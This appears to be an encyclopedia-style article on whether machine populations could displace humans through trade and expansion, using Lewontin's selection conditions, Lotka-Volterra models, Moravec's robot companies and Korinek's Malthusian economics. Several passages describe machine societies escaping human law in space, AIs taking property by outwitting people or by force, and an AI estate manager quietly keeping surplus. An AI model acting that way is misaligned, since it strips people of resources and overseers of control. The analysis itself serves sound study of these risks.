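# Competition for resources between AI-led and biological civilisations

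## The question and the concepts it needs

Competition for resources between AI-led and biological civilisations is a scenario from writing on the long-term future. In it, a society run by machines displaces or outgrows a society of living people through ordinary trade and expansion, without a war. A biological civilisation is one whose members and decision-makers are living organisms, though it may own and use many machines. In an AI-led civilisation, AI systems make the decisions and machines do the work. Its AI systems and robots form a machine population, whose members can be copied, maintained and scrapped.

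Machines may need fewer resources than people to keep going, and they may multiply faster. If both depend on the same land and sunlight, a little more of each could pass to the machines every year. The question is when selection favours the more efficient population, and what happens to the other one.

Suppose two settlements share a very large, mostly empty plain. One has 99,000 people and the other has 1,000 machines. They trade ore, tools and designs, and neither steals from or attacks the other. Both claim new ground at the frontier, the outer edge of settlement, where land goes to whoever arrives first. The sunlight falling on the plain is a fixed resource, meaning that no amount of effort will produce more of it. Some time later, the machines hold most of the plain.

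The people may have lost only their share of the total. If they have grown to 200,000 while the machines have grown to 2 million, there are twice as many people as before, possibly richer ones, and they make up 9 per cent of the total. Their absolute number may instead have fallen, to 50,000 say, and settled there, or they may be extinct. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but evidence for a falling share is not evidence for extinction. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) treats humanoid robots as a second population beside humanity and uses "parity" to mean equal numbers, with no implication about power or displacement.

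Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a story in which all three outcomes occur. Robots with legal rights become the main producers and consumers, which leaves humans a small minority of customers and voters. Then, in one region after another, farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops. Food runs short and most people starve. Nobody sets out to kill them, although machines kill some violent protesters towards the end. The story has no probability attached, but it shows that the step from a small share to hunger requires land that both sides want and people with no effective claim to it.

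### What selection requires

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some heritable or copied variants multiply faster than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual three conditions for it in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals must vary, the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three conditions hold, the population evolves.

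Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance. He argued that the principle applies to anything that meets the conditions, including whole populations, and that traits can be inherited through culture as well as genes. For settlements, variation would mean that some run on people and others on machines, or that some put their surplus into new settlements while others spend it at home. Inheritance would mean that a daughter settlement takes over its founder's way of life, including its software, charter and saving habits. Different rates of multiplication would mean that some kinds of settlement found more daughter settlements than others, or lose fewer of them. For firms, the equivalent of founding settlements is opening branches or creating spin-offs, and the equivalent of losing them is bankruptcy.

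Inheritance is the condition for selection that most needs checking. A copied program is identical to the original, but a colony of people may drop its founders' customs within a generation or two, and then whatever made the founders expand so fast does not spread with their descendants. In 1970, Lewontin complained that biologists had a great deal of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism and almost no direct evidence for it. The same caution applies here. Selection among settlements is logically possible, but only evidence can show whether settlements reliably pass on their traits.

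One population can gain share relative to another without scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still become a larger proportion of the total. Similarly, machines could gain share on an open frontier with enough land for everybody, and people would lose only relative share.

An advantage can also depend on the surroundings. Lewontin describes experiments by the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on strands of RNA that an enzyme copied in a test tube. In plain solution, an ordinary strand and a mutant both doubled every minute. When the solution contained a chemical that interfered with copying, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary strand every 4.1. Low upkeep is likewise a large advantage where everyone is short of energy but a small one where energy is plentiful.

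Philosophers have found counterexamples to the three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes one from Peter Godfrey-Smith that bears directly on machines. Two variants leave the same number of offspring on average, but one does so in half the time and takes over. By a simple count of offspring, a person who leaves two descendants in thirty years is as fertile as a machine that leaves two copies in one year. The same entry gives both Lewontin's 1970 wording of the conditions and his 1978 version, which refers to individuals within one species. People and machines are not one species, so the scenario needs the 1970 wording.

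Selection could also act among AIs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) warn in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that it may favour selfish traits. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the alignment with people that selection favours may not be enough to sustain them.

### How a growth gap compounds

Let x be the machines' share of the combined population, g₁ the growth rate of the machines and g₂ that of the people. Then the share changes at the rate

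dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g₁ − g₂)

Zaccone and colleagues derive this result by arithmetic, without assuming anything about why either population grows. Only the difference between the two growth rates matters, so the people's share falls whenever machines grow faster, even if the number of people is also rising. The two populations become equal in size when the difference in growth rates, accumulated over time, equals the natural logarithm of the starting ratio of people to machines, which is about 4.6 for a ratio of 99 to 1.

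Suppose the people grow continuously at 2 per cent a year and the machines at 3. The gap is 0.01, and parity takes 4.6 / 0.01, or about 460 years. For much of that time there is little to see. After 230 years the machines are still only 9 per cent of the total. And at parity the people have multiplied almost ten-thousandfold, from 99,000 to nearly a billion, which is an odd way to lose a competition. (It also takes a remarkably large plain.)

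If the machines instead double every year, their continuous growth rate is about 69 per cent, the gap is about 0.67, and parity comes in roughly 7 years. The human settlement grows by 15 per cent in that time. This leaves less than one generation to revise the rules, compared with some eighteen in the slow version.

The actual starting ratio of robots to people is far lower than 1 in 100. Zaccone and colleagues start with some 10,000 humanoids in 2025, which makes the natural logarithm of the ratio of people to robots 13.6, and fit a curve through a forecast of a billion in 2050. The curve gives about 4 billion robots in 2100, compared with 10.2 billion people, so robots would not have reached parity by then. To equal the number of people by 2050, robots would have to increase by 73.5 per cent a year for 25 years. These figures are only as reliable as the forecast, which comes largely from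 the bank Morgan Stanley.

The comparison's figures for human growth are firmer. They come from a United Nations projection in which growth falls from about 0.9 per cent a year now to 0.5 per cent by 2050, and the population begins to shrink slowly after the mid-2080s. The projection shows this decline without assuming any competition from machines, so a falling population would not by itself be a sign of displacement.

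### When the plain is full

Nothing in the share equation limits growth. On a real plain both populations run into a ceiling, and ecologists have described that situation since the 1920s with the Lotka-Volterra competition equations. In the notation of *Graphical Analysis of Lotka-Volterra Competition Model*, a university exercise sheet, they are

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + αN₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + βN₁)/K₂)

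Here N₁ is the number of machines and N₂ the number of people, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those numbers change. r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates each population would have on an almost empty plain. The carrying capacities K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of machines and people the plain would support if the other population were absent. The coefficient α is the effect of one person on the growth of the machines, and β is the effect of one machine on the growth of the people. The textbook chapter *Direct competition and mutualism* explains that each coefficient is a ratio, the effect of one member of the other population divided by the effect of one more member of the population itself. A value of 0 means that the other population has no effect, and a value of 1 means that each of its members slows growth as much as one more member of the population itself would.

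Suppose the plain can support 1,000 machines or 100 people. If both use identical resources, the textbook setting is α = β = 1. People stop increasing when the two populations together reach 100, but machines don't stop until the total reaches 1,000. Between those totals, the number of people falls while the number of machines rises, until there are 1,000 machines and no people. Stratton (2010), in *Case Studies in Ecology and Evolution*, describes the effect as a reduction in one species' effective carrying capacity. For the people, that capacity is K₂ − βN₁, which falls from 100 when there are no machines to −900 when there are 1,000.

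In competitive exclusion, one population disappears because another lives on the same limiting resource and needs less of it. In *The Limits to AIs*, the chemist Ugo Bardi recounts the classic demonstration from 1934. The Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* into one flask with one food supply, and one species died out.

Now let each population affect the other at only 0.05. A thousand machines then weigh on the people like 50 additional people. Setting both growth rates to zero gives

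N₂ = (K₂ − βK₁)/(1 − αβ) = (100 − 50)/0.9975 ≈ 50

and about 997 machines. The people survive, at half the number they would have had alone. Ecologists call this niche separation, coexistence because two populations depend on sufficiently different resources or places.

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in the result, but they set how quickly the plain fills up. While there is still open land, the difference in growth rates determines who gets it. Once the plain is full, overlap and carrying capacity determine who can stay.

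Once the machines are established, people persist only if K₂ is greater than βK₁, which in the example means β has to stay below 0.1. Better panels or chips could raise the machines' carrying capacity, K₁, and so lower this limit. The table gives the final numbers for a few cases, all of which assume that 100 people could be supported if there were no machines.

| Machines the plain supports alone | Effect of each on the other (α = β) | Machines at the end | People at the end |
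|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 997 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 999 | 90 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 1,999 | 80 |

Doubling the machines' capacity turns an overlap in resource use that people could survive into one they can't, so the overlap has to shrink as the machines' capacity grows.

Such a separation could happen without anyone planning it. When the two sides share ground, each raises the price of land and energy for the other, and a side that can live where the other has little reason to go avoids those higher prices. Bardi compares the result to a treeline, the altitude above which trees cannot grow and so no longer shade the grass. Solar panels do badly under cloud, in humid air and at high latitudes, and he estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people. In orbit, sunlight continuously delivers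 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground after losses. Machines might therefore settle mostly in space and leave the temperate and polar regions to people.

Bardi's essay, written with Anthropic's language model Claude, is speculative, and the last rows of the table show where it is weakest. A civilisation in orbit could become thousands of times larger than any on the ground. Even if each machine used only a little of Earth's copper or desert, their total demand might then exceed what people can give up. The effect on people depends on this total, βN₁, which is not limited by the machines living mostly elsewhere.

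LibreTexts' *Lotka-Volterra formulation* gives four outcomes for the model: the first species excludes the second, the second excludes the first, the two coexist, or the species with the advantage in starting numbers excludes the other. With carrying capacities of 1,000 machines and 100 people, the fourth outcome requires α above 10 and β above 0.1, so each person would have to keep out more than ten machines. A person's own consumption would not do that, but legal ownership of land might.

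The equations also leave out trade. Both coefficients are positive, so each side can only hinder the other, whereas settlements that exchange goods may each gain through comparative advantage, the ability to make a good while giving up less of other goods. Zaccone and colleagues leave the sign of the coupling open in an extension of their model. Robots might increase the human population through care and health technology or reduce it through the economy, and the researchers see no data yet that could settle the question.

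### Efficiency, and four assumptions to check

A coefficient of 1 is questionable. If a machine needs a tenth of what a person needs, it should crowd people a tenth as much as another person would (β = 0.1), and a person should crowd machines ten times as much as another machine would (α = 10). With these values, neither population excludes the other, and any mixture that exactly uses up the supply persists unchanged. The outcome then depends on which population can still sustain itself when the resource is scarcest.

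That depends on efficiency, meaning useful output per unit of upkeep. Upkeep is what one member of a population needs to keep going and replace itself; for people it is subsistence, including what they need to raise children. Suppose a machine needs 1 unit of energy for upkeep and makes 3 units of goods, while a person needs 10 and makes 20. The person makes nearly seven times as much, but the machine is more efficient because it makes 3 units of goods per unit of energy, compared with the person's 2. If the settlements bid for energy and the price reaches 2.5 units of goods, the machine has half a unit left over to put towards another machine, while the person owes 25 out of an income of 20. Machines can go on multiplying and bidding until the price nears 3, but people who live by their work alone can't cover their upkeep once it rises above 2.

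Efficiency in this sense is different from welfare, intelligence and profit. The person may be happier and cleverer than the machine, and at a price of 3 the machine earns no profit. Efficiency also does not guarantee growth, since a settlement can spend its whole surplus on festivals.

Machines do not necessarily compare well with humans in their use of resources. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that energy use could decide whether humans or machines do undemanding jobs. It also argues that humans have an advantage in materials, because their bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while most present machines depend on materials whose supply is in irreversible decline.

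Every version of the scenario makes some assumption about replication, shared resources, ownership and coordination, and the answer turns on which.

Replication depends on whether machines can build machines. Human-run factories can produce billions of robots, but those robots still depend on people to replace them. Zaccone and colleagues show that robot-driven growth sustains itself only if robots produce new ones faster than old ones retire. With a service life of ten years, a tenth of the stock retires annually. In their model, reaching parity by 2100 would require robots to add about 13 per cent of their own number each year from 2050, in addition to what ordinary factories continue to make. That single rate also combines mining, energy, chips and assembly without showing whether machines can handle each of them, and a gap in any one leaves the machines dependent on someone else.

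The terms α and β describe how far both populations need the same resources in the same places. Competition can affect people through prices even if no machine ever comes near them. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* argues that if food stays scarce while the rest of the economy grows enormously, an income that is minute in relative terms will buy only a minute amount of food, and most people might not survive the boom. It cites the part biofuels played in recent famines as a precedent.

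People who use resources inefficiently can still survive if they own some of them. Suppose the person who could not pay 2.5 for energy owns 20 units of the supply. She lives on ten and rents out the other ten, so she gets richer as the machines bid more. Her income is rent, which comes from owning a fixed resource rather than from work. People may also own the machines, but they keep these benefits only as long as they keep their property rights.

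Coordination concerns whether anyone can hold the competition back. Suppose a hundred equal settlements agree to grow at 2 per cent a year, but one secretly grows at 3 per cent. The others together again start out 99 times as large as the defector, so it takes about 460 years to match their combined size. If it instead doubles every year, they have about seven years to notice and respond before it matches them.

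## Moravec's robot companies: people priced out of existence

Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, described in the 1990s how an economy of machines could end the human species without anyone intending it. The core of his argument is a short passage in his book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999). The computer scientist Bill Joy reprinted the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) and called it a textbook dystopia.

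In Moravec's passage, companies run by robots compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and their bidding drives up prices. People need the same things to eat and keep warm, and when they can no longer pay, they are "squeezed out of existence" as a side effect of the competition.

Suppose a hectare of wheat earns a tenant farmer $1,000 a year, and two robot companies could each earn $5,000 a year from the same land with a chip plant. The companies would bid against each other, without considering the farmer, until the rent neared $5,000 and the farmer had to leave. If this happened to enough hectares, the people who ate the wheat would struggle to get food.

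Moravec expects this outcome only if the market is completely free. Real governments tax and regulate, which he thinks probably gives people more time, perhaps a lot more.

Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) describes a similar danger, but one that arises as prices fall. Robots take over farming and manufacturing, and almost everyone else lives by serving or amusing other people. Today people can live this way because farmers and factory workers buy services such as haircuts, which gives hairdressers money for food. Robots don't need haircuts, so once they have replaced those workers, money flows into the primary industries and stops flowing out. In the extreme case, which Moravec calls ridiculous, robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can afford.

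In both texts, survival depends on whether a person's income covers the price of staying alive. In the book, the companies bid that price up, so a pension would have to keep rising with their bids. In the essay, people lose their income while the warehouses are full of goods, so a modest pension would be enough.

### A pension from birth

Moravec points out that a company can replace its workers, but under present law its shareholders go on collecting dividends until they sell. He compares these shareholders to feudal lords, who lived off land that serfs worked, while townspeople made a living by selling to the lords and to each other. He doubts that a large majority with votes and plenty of free time would put up with this arrangement for long.

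James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested in the early 1980s that every citizen should receive stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. In Moravec's version, which works through social security, the state taxes robot companies, pays out the money as pensions and gradually lowers the retirement age until it reaches birth. He says in Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that this would retire the entire human race.

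The other part of the remedy is to build the law into the companies. A company's planning software may be far cleverer than any person, but a much simpler set of modules scores the outcomes it considers. Voters, who would never include robots, would require those scores to reflect all of corporate law, including human rights and antitrust rules. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat. If one went wrong anyway, "police" clauses would oblige the others to cut it off or suppress it by force.

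Under these rules, selection among companies works in people's favour. Tax is a company's biggest expense, and most of its income comes from human customers, so a company that loses people's interest goes bankrupt. Companies still vary and still grow at different rates, as Lewontin's conditions require, but voters and customers decide which variants do well.

Moravec's best evidence that such an arrangement can last is the Gulf oil states. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used oil money and foreign labour to give their citizens free health care, education and undemanding jobs within a generation. This is reasonable evidence that a society can live on income its citizens do not work for, but weaker evidence about taxing robots, because robot companies, unlike oil fields, can move to countries with lower taxes.

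Moravec himself expects poorer countries to attract industry with low taxes, since companies will no longer need a trained workforce. He also expects large states to give way to small "tribes", and a tribe that taxes too heavily will drive its companies away and lose the revenue. Competition between tax authorities therefore limits the pension, and nothing in the essay guarantees that the limit will be above subsistence. Moravec also expects companies to understand their customers' minds well enough to steer them as adults steer toddlers. This is a problem because the customers are also the voters who are supposed to control the companies.

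### Beyond the reach of the tax

The same taxes push companies into space. Taxes on Earth will be high for large and dangerous facilities, but companies need such facilities for the research that keeps them ahead in Earth's markets. So a company sends a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where the colony can grow to almost any size using local material and energy. At first, the colony is a research division that sends product designs back to Earth and receives market feedback.

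When the parent company fails, its division has to survive on its own. Moravec calls it an Ex, short for ex-company. He also describes ex-humans. To become robots of unlimited power, people must give up their legal standing as humans, including their income, their vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they get complete freedom in space and enough money to set up a homestead there.

An ex-company keeps its built-in laws, but they seldom apply far from people. They also matter less each time it redesigns itself without direction from voters. Moravec expects each Ex to have a constitution, a set of basic principles that it rarely changes. Constitutions will differ, and Exes with more effective ones will slowly become more numerous. This is selection in Lewontin's sense, with the constitution as the inherited trait, and human customers no longer influence it.

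An Ex that cannot keep up with its neighbours is likely to be eaten, and its matter and energy will then be used for somebody else's goals. Outright war is rare, according to an extract from a 1995 profile of Moravec in the archive of Elon University, because fighting uses up energy and a third party can eat what is left. Even without war, the machines in the extract convert all the local material into more machines and use all the available sunlight to run them. In Moravec's essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, as robots expand, less and less of their territory is open frontier, and success depends increasingly on making better use of the matter and space they already hold, the same change that took place on the shared plain when it filled up.

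The scenario therefore combines displacement on Earth with divergence in space. On Earth, companies compete with people for land and energy, and only law and taxation keep the companies from taking it all. In space, machine societies develop away from people and become increasingly unlike the companies that founded them. In Bardi's account, machines and people separate because machines find more energy in orbit. In Moravec's, the separation also depends on a legal border, and he suggests no rules that would bind the Exes beyond it.

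Moravec allows that activities in space, where the economy grows faster than Earth's, could threaten the planet, in which case the police clauses might have to become a planetary defence. In his *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, the "tame" superintelligences support people only for a while, and the future belongs to the "wild" ones. This doesn't alarm him much, because he regards the machines as humanity's children and thinks parents should bow out when they can no longer contribute. Joy sees the same prospect as plain extinction. They disagree much more about how bad the outcome would be than about whether to expect it.

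### The marsupials

In a passage that Joy quotes, Moravec says that species almost never survive an encounter with a superior competitor, and he uses the fossil record as a precedent for displacement in a free market. South America was once populated by marsupials, including pouched versions of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continent to North America, placental mammals came south. They had slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and reproductive systems, and within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the marsupials.

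Palaeontologists now give a different account of this exchange of animals, which they call the Great American Biotic Interchange. South America had placental mammals long before the isthmus existed. According to *The latitudinal diversity gradient in South American mammals revisited*, both marsupials and xenarthrans, the placental group that includes sloths and armadillos, go back about 65 million years there. Rodents appear about 41 million years ago and monkeys about 29 million. Marsupials lived alongside placentals for tens of millions of years and still live in South America, which would be hard to explain if a placental body were enough to outcompete them.

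The exchange was also too slow to fit easily into a few thousand years. *In the Wake of Invasion*, a study of South American rodents, estimates that the isthmus was complete around 3.5 million years ago and that the main waves of migration began about 2.7 million years ago. But ground sloths had reached North America by about 9 million years ago, and a member of the raccoon family had reached South America by about 7.3 million. *The Great American Biotic Interchange revisited* describes a series of pulses, as falling sea levels and glacial cycles opened the route from time to time. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, which dates the isthmus to around 3 million years ago, also treats environmental changes as a possible trigger.

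The sparassodonts, native South American predators closely related to marsupials, fit Moravec's analogy best. One of them, *Thylacosmilus atrox*, had sabre teeth and weighed about 117 kilograms. It disappeared, and placental carnivores, including the sabre-toothed cat *Smilodon*, took over as the continent's predators. This looks like a clear example of competitive exclusion.

Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, checked whether the two kinds of sabre-tooth could have competed. They collected 156 fossil records of *Thylacosmilus* and two species of *Smilodon* and looked up the temperature and rainfall at each site when the animal lived. They then measured how much the species' climates overlapped between 3.8 and 1.8 million years ago, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

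*Thylacosmilus* and *Smilodon populator*, the more widespread *Smilodon* species in South America, scored only 0.10 for climate similarity, no more than chance would produce. *Thylacosmilus* and *Smilodon fatalis* scored 0.34, which was greater than chance. *Smilodon fatalis* could therefore have lived in the climate of *Thylacosmilus*, but the two probably never met, because *Thylacosmilus* lived only in what is now Argentina, where nobody has recorded *Smilodon fatalis*.

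The study did not find competition, but it does not rule it out. Its results rest on very few fossils. For the two-million-year window, the researchers had 12 records of *Thylacosmilus*, 10 of *Smilodon fatalis* and 6 of *Smilodon populator*. Their climate data come in squares one degree across, about 110 kilometres from north to south, which is too coarse to show whether two predators hunted in the same valley.

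Dates offer stronger evidence. Freitas-Oliveira and colleagues cite two studies from 2022 in which high extinction rates among sparassodonts began 16 or 17 million years ago. Placental carnivores arrived between 9 and 3 million years ago, so the decline began at least 7 million years before them. The proposed causes include the rise of the Andes and changes in sea level and atmospheric carbon dioxide. *Thylacosmilus* may have been especially vulnerable because it tolerated a narrower range of conditions than *Smilodon* on most of the measures. But Freitas-Oliveira and colleagues also mention that sparassodont extinctions increased as the carnivores arrived, so the carnivores may have finished off a group that was already declining.

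The imbalance in the exchange still needs explaining. More than half of the mammal genera now living in South America descend from northern immigrants, while only 10 per cent of North American genera have southern ancestors. *In the Wake of Invasion* lists several possible reasons, including differences in land area, available habitat, the pool of species on each side and how the animals used resources. Competition could be part of the explanation, but these percentages only measure each group's share of living genera. If a few northern rodents arrived and split into dozens of new genera, the northern share would rise even if no southern animal had died out.

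One set of predators in Argentina also cannot settle the question for the whole continent. Carrillo, Forasiepi and colleagues (2015), in *Neotropical mammal diversity and the Great American Biotic Interchange*, found that tropical and temperate South America already had distinct mammal faunas in the Miocene, the epoch that ended about 5 million years ago. Competition is still a plausible partial explanation for the uneven exchange as a whole, but it is doubtful that it contributed to the loss of the native predators. Neither case supports Moravec's rule that the inferior competitor almost never survives.

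His economic argument does not need the comparison with marsupials, which, unlike people, could not own land or collect pensions. Without that comparison, the argument rests on his claims about markets, which he only sketches.

### What the scenario takes for granted

In the passage in *Robot*, Moravec treats humans only as buyers of land, not as owners who could sell it. If the wheat farmer had owned the hectare, the bidding would have made her richer, and she could have bought bread for as long as someone still grew wheat. If a few families owned all the land, everyone else would depend on those families' spending or on the tax. Moravec does not specify who owns what, a gap that the economist Anton Korinek later addressed with a formal model.

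It is also unclear why the price of necessities should rise faster than people's incomes. Suppose pensions take a fixed fifth of company revenue and the number of pensioners stays the same. If revenue grows tenfold, so does each pension, and people are worse off only if food becomes more than ten times as expensive. If the pension is a fixed sum, a doubling of food prices halves the amount of food it can buy. Because the supply of land is fixed, food might well become expensive while manufactured goods get cheaper, but robots might also learn to grow the same crop on a tenth of the land. Moravec does not work out which effect would be larger.

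In Moravec's 1993 essay, the companies earn most of their income from human customers, so a company that helped to price people out of existence would be destroying its own market. To carry on without people, companies would have to survive by selling to each other, and their human shareholders would have to accept endless expansion instead of dividends. Moravec removes the owners of operations in space by having the parent company fail. But when a company fails on Earth, its creditors normally take over its assets, and Moravec does not explain why they would give up something as valuable as a productive asteroid. Perhaps nobody could enforce a claim at that distance, but then the owners would have lost control before the parent company failed.

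## Korinek's economy of people and machines

Moravec left open who owns the land that his robot companies bid for. Anton Korinek, an economist now at the University of Virginia, addresses this question in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), using a small model in which people and machines live off the same fixed resource. Thomas Malthus, named in the title, argued in 1798 that a population grows until its members have barely enough to live on, and both populations in the model do this.

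The main record of the model is a set of slides from talks that Korinek gave in 2018 and 2019. The slides state the results with occasional one-line intuitions but no proofs. In his July CV, Korinek (2024) lists "The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents" as a working paper, but the more recent list on his faculty page, Darden School of Business' *Anton Korinek*, does not include it. A draft of the full paper may exist, but he does not seem to have published one. Readers can rederive the results for the simplest case from his equations, but the more general result about the long run is harder to check.

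Korinek describes people and machines in the same terms, whereas economists normally treat people as agents who consume and work, and machines as objects that firms invest in. In his description, each population absorbs resources, supplies work and changes in number according to what it absorbs. He told the Darden School of Business in 2019 that "humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". If each member of a population absorbs an amount x, next year's population is this year's multiplied by G(x), which rises with x. Upkeep is the value of x at which G(x) equals 1, so the population stays constant.

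The second population in the equations can be something other than robots. Korinek suggests large technology companies, which absorb resources to maintain and improve themselves while their shareholders have little control, or rich people who have enhanced their bodies and minds.

Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, tries to measure how much people and machines each absorb now. In the US national accounts for the second quarter of 2018, he counts consumption, 68 per cent of GDP, as absorption by people, and investment, 18 per cent, as absorption by machines. The two share the 17 per cent that government spends. He thinks this badly understates the machines' share, because companies record much of their spending on software and computing as a running cost rather than as investment. But investment also includes new houses, which people live in, and counting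 these as absorption by machines overstates the machines' share.

### The frontier

The simplest version has one good, one fixed resource T, such as land or energy, and this production function:

Y = Tᵃ(AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵃ

Y is total output. Lₕ is the number of people and Lₘ the number of machines, while Aₕ and Aₘ are the amounts of work that one person and one machine do. The exponent *a* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the fixed resource matters. In a competitive economy, it is also the share of output that landowners receive as rent. The other exponent is also less than 1, so each additional person or machine adds less output than the one before, because more of them share the same land.

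With upkeep of sₕ for a person and sₘ for a machine, both populations hold steady when output exactly covers everybody's upkeep:

sₕLₕ + sₘLₘ = Y

Many combinations of people and machines satisfy this. Korinek's Malthusian frontier consists of the efficient combinations, in which neither population could be larger without making the other smaller. People own everything at one end of the frontier, which he calls the human maximum, and machines own everything at the other. In between, each population owns its own labour and they divide the land.

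Machines are not automatically useful to people, even to people who own them. Suppose people live alone and have reached their maximum number, so that the average person produces exactly sₕ. A new machine does the work of Aₘ/Aₕ people, but on crowded land it adds only a fraction 1 − *a* of what that many people produce on average. It pays for itself if this addition is at least sₘ, which gives the condition

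(1 − a)Aₘ/sₘ ≥ Aₕ/sₕ

Each ratio A/s measures efficiency, or work per unit of upkeep. If *a* is one half, a machine has to be twice as efficient as a person before people can increase their numbers by keeping it. A machine that is only 1.5 times as efficient would consume more than it adds. The required efficiency is so high because a machine has to cover its upkeep from its work alone, whereas people also live on rent.

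By the same reasoning, machines that own the land gain from keeping people only if people are at least twice as efficient as machines. So when machines are between half and twice as efficient as people, whichever population owns the land gains nothing from keeping the other. Owning the land can therefore protect the less efficient population, much as a head start in numbers can decide the outcome in the Lotka-Volterra model.

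### A worked example

The figures in this example are calculated from Korinek's equations and do not come from his slides. Let *a* = 1/2, T = Aₕ = sₕ = sₘ = 1 and Aₘ = 4. A machine then needs as much upkeep as a person and does four times the work. One unit of people could represent a million people.

Without machines, people's output is the square root of their number and their upkeep equals their number, so their population settles at 1. Half of each person's income is wages and half is rent.

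Now suppose that people own the land and start building machines. They stop when the last machine adds only its upkeep of 1 to output, which happens when the total amount of work, Lₕ + 4Lₘ, reaches 4. Output is then 2, so Lₕ + Lₘ must also equal 2. This gives 4/3 units of people and 2/3 units of machines. The human wage falls from 1/2 to 1/4, but total rent doubles to 1 and now makes up three quarters of people's income. The machines earn exactly their upkeep, so the arithmetic is the same whether people own them or, in Korinek's alternative reading, they are "emancipated but broke".

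If machines own the land instead, they multiply until there are 4 units of them, which do 16 units of work. A person who arrived with only labour to sell would earn an eighth of subsistence.

| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output | Human wage (subsistence = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| People | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1/4 |
| People own 5/9, machines 4/9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/6 |
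| Machines | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1/8 |

Output is highest in the row with no people. An economist who watched only GDP would see an uninterrupted boom on the way there.

The wage is also below subsistence in every row, including the row without machines, so people in this model never live by work alone. The human population figures assume that people share the rent. If a tenth of them owned all the land and shared nothing, then at the human maximum the rest would earn only a quarter of what they need and would starve. Korinek treats "humans" as one owner, so his model can show how much rent humans receive in total but not how many of them get any.

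People can tax land instead of owning it. In the example, a tax of five ninths on land rent, paid out to people, would support one unit of people and two of machines even if machines owned all the land. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, explain that land is good to tax because its supply stays the same however high the rate, so the tax transfers rent without reducing output. Land also can't move to another country, unlike Moravec's robot companies. But it is hard to separate the rent of a fixed resource from the return on what somebody has built or discovered. For example, a heavy tax on known deposits of rare earths, which look fixed, would discourage companies from looking for more.

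### What happens as machines improve

Korinek then considers a more general economy with many goods, in which machine productivity grows without limit. He concludes, in what he calls the "Iron Law of Population/Law of Iron Population", that the human wage and the number of people both go to zero unless at least one of three conditions holds. People survive if machines hold no property, if the fixed resources needed to produce people's necessities have no value to machines, or if human work remains essential to something machines can't do without.

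The wage falls because better machines make it worthwhile to have more machines. The machines do so much work on each hectare that one more human worker adds almost nothing. In the example, once a machine does 100 times the work of a person, the wage is a hundredth of subsistence if people own the land and half that if machines do.

When people own everything, this doesn't hurt them, because the same improvement raises the rent they receive. With machines 100 times as productive as people, the land supports about 25 times as many people as it did without machines, and 99 per cent of their income is rent.

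In the simple model, people can survive with a small share of the land, although Korinek's wording suggests that they must own everything. If they keep a tenth of the land, their population is 0.22 when a machine does the work of four people and 4.8 when it does the work of a hundred. Their population grows as machines improve because a tenth of the rent becomes a large sum. They could also farm their tenth without machines, which would always support at least a tenth of the original population. In this model, people die out only if their share of the land shrinks faster than the rents grow.

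So the result depends on whether people keep their property. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists several ways they could lose it. Within the law, machines might start out with some wealth or accumulate it because they are more productive or more patient than people. Outside the law, they might outwit people or use force. A computer virus already takes computing power without owning anything. Korinek's earlier talk adds "agency rents", which a manager can keep because the owners cannot supervise him closely. In the same way, a machine that runs an estate for its human owners might keep a little more than its upkeep each year.

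A rule against machine property would also have to deal with companies, which already own land. If an AI system makes a company's decisions and the shareholders can't overrule it, the machine has the use of the land even though the company is the registered owner. Enhanced people would be even harder to exclude because they have the same legal rights as everyone else. Korinek's policy suggestions include reserving certain property for people and paying them a regular subsistence income.

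People can survive without much property if machines have no use for the fixed resources behind human necessities. Machines then never bid for wheat land, and the price of bread depends only on what people can pay each other. This condition, called niche separation, is demanding because it must hold for every fixed input. If machines don't need farmland but buy phosphate for their batteries, fertiliser becomes more expensive, and so does bread. Energy is a more obvious overlap. In *The economics of transformative AI*, a lecture from late 2025, Korinek points out that food takes a lot of energy to produce and says there are many reasons to expect wages to fall faster than energy prices.

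The separation can also fail after working for a long time, because technology changes which resources are valuable. Orbital slots had no market value in 1900, but Korinek and Lockwood include them, along with radio spectrum and rare earths, among the fixed resources that may matter more in an economy run on AI.
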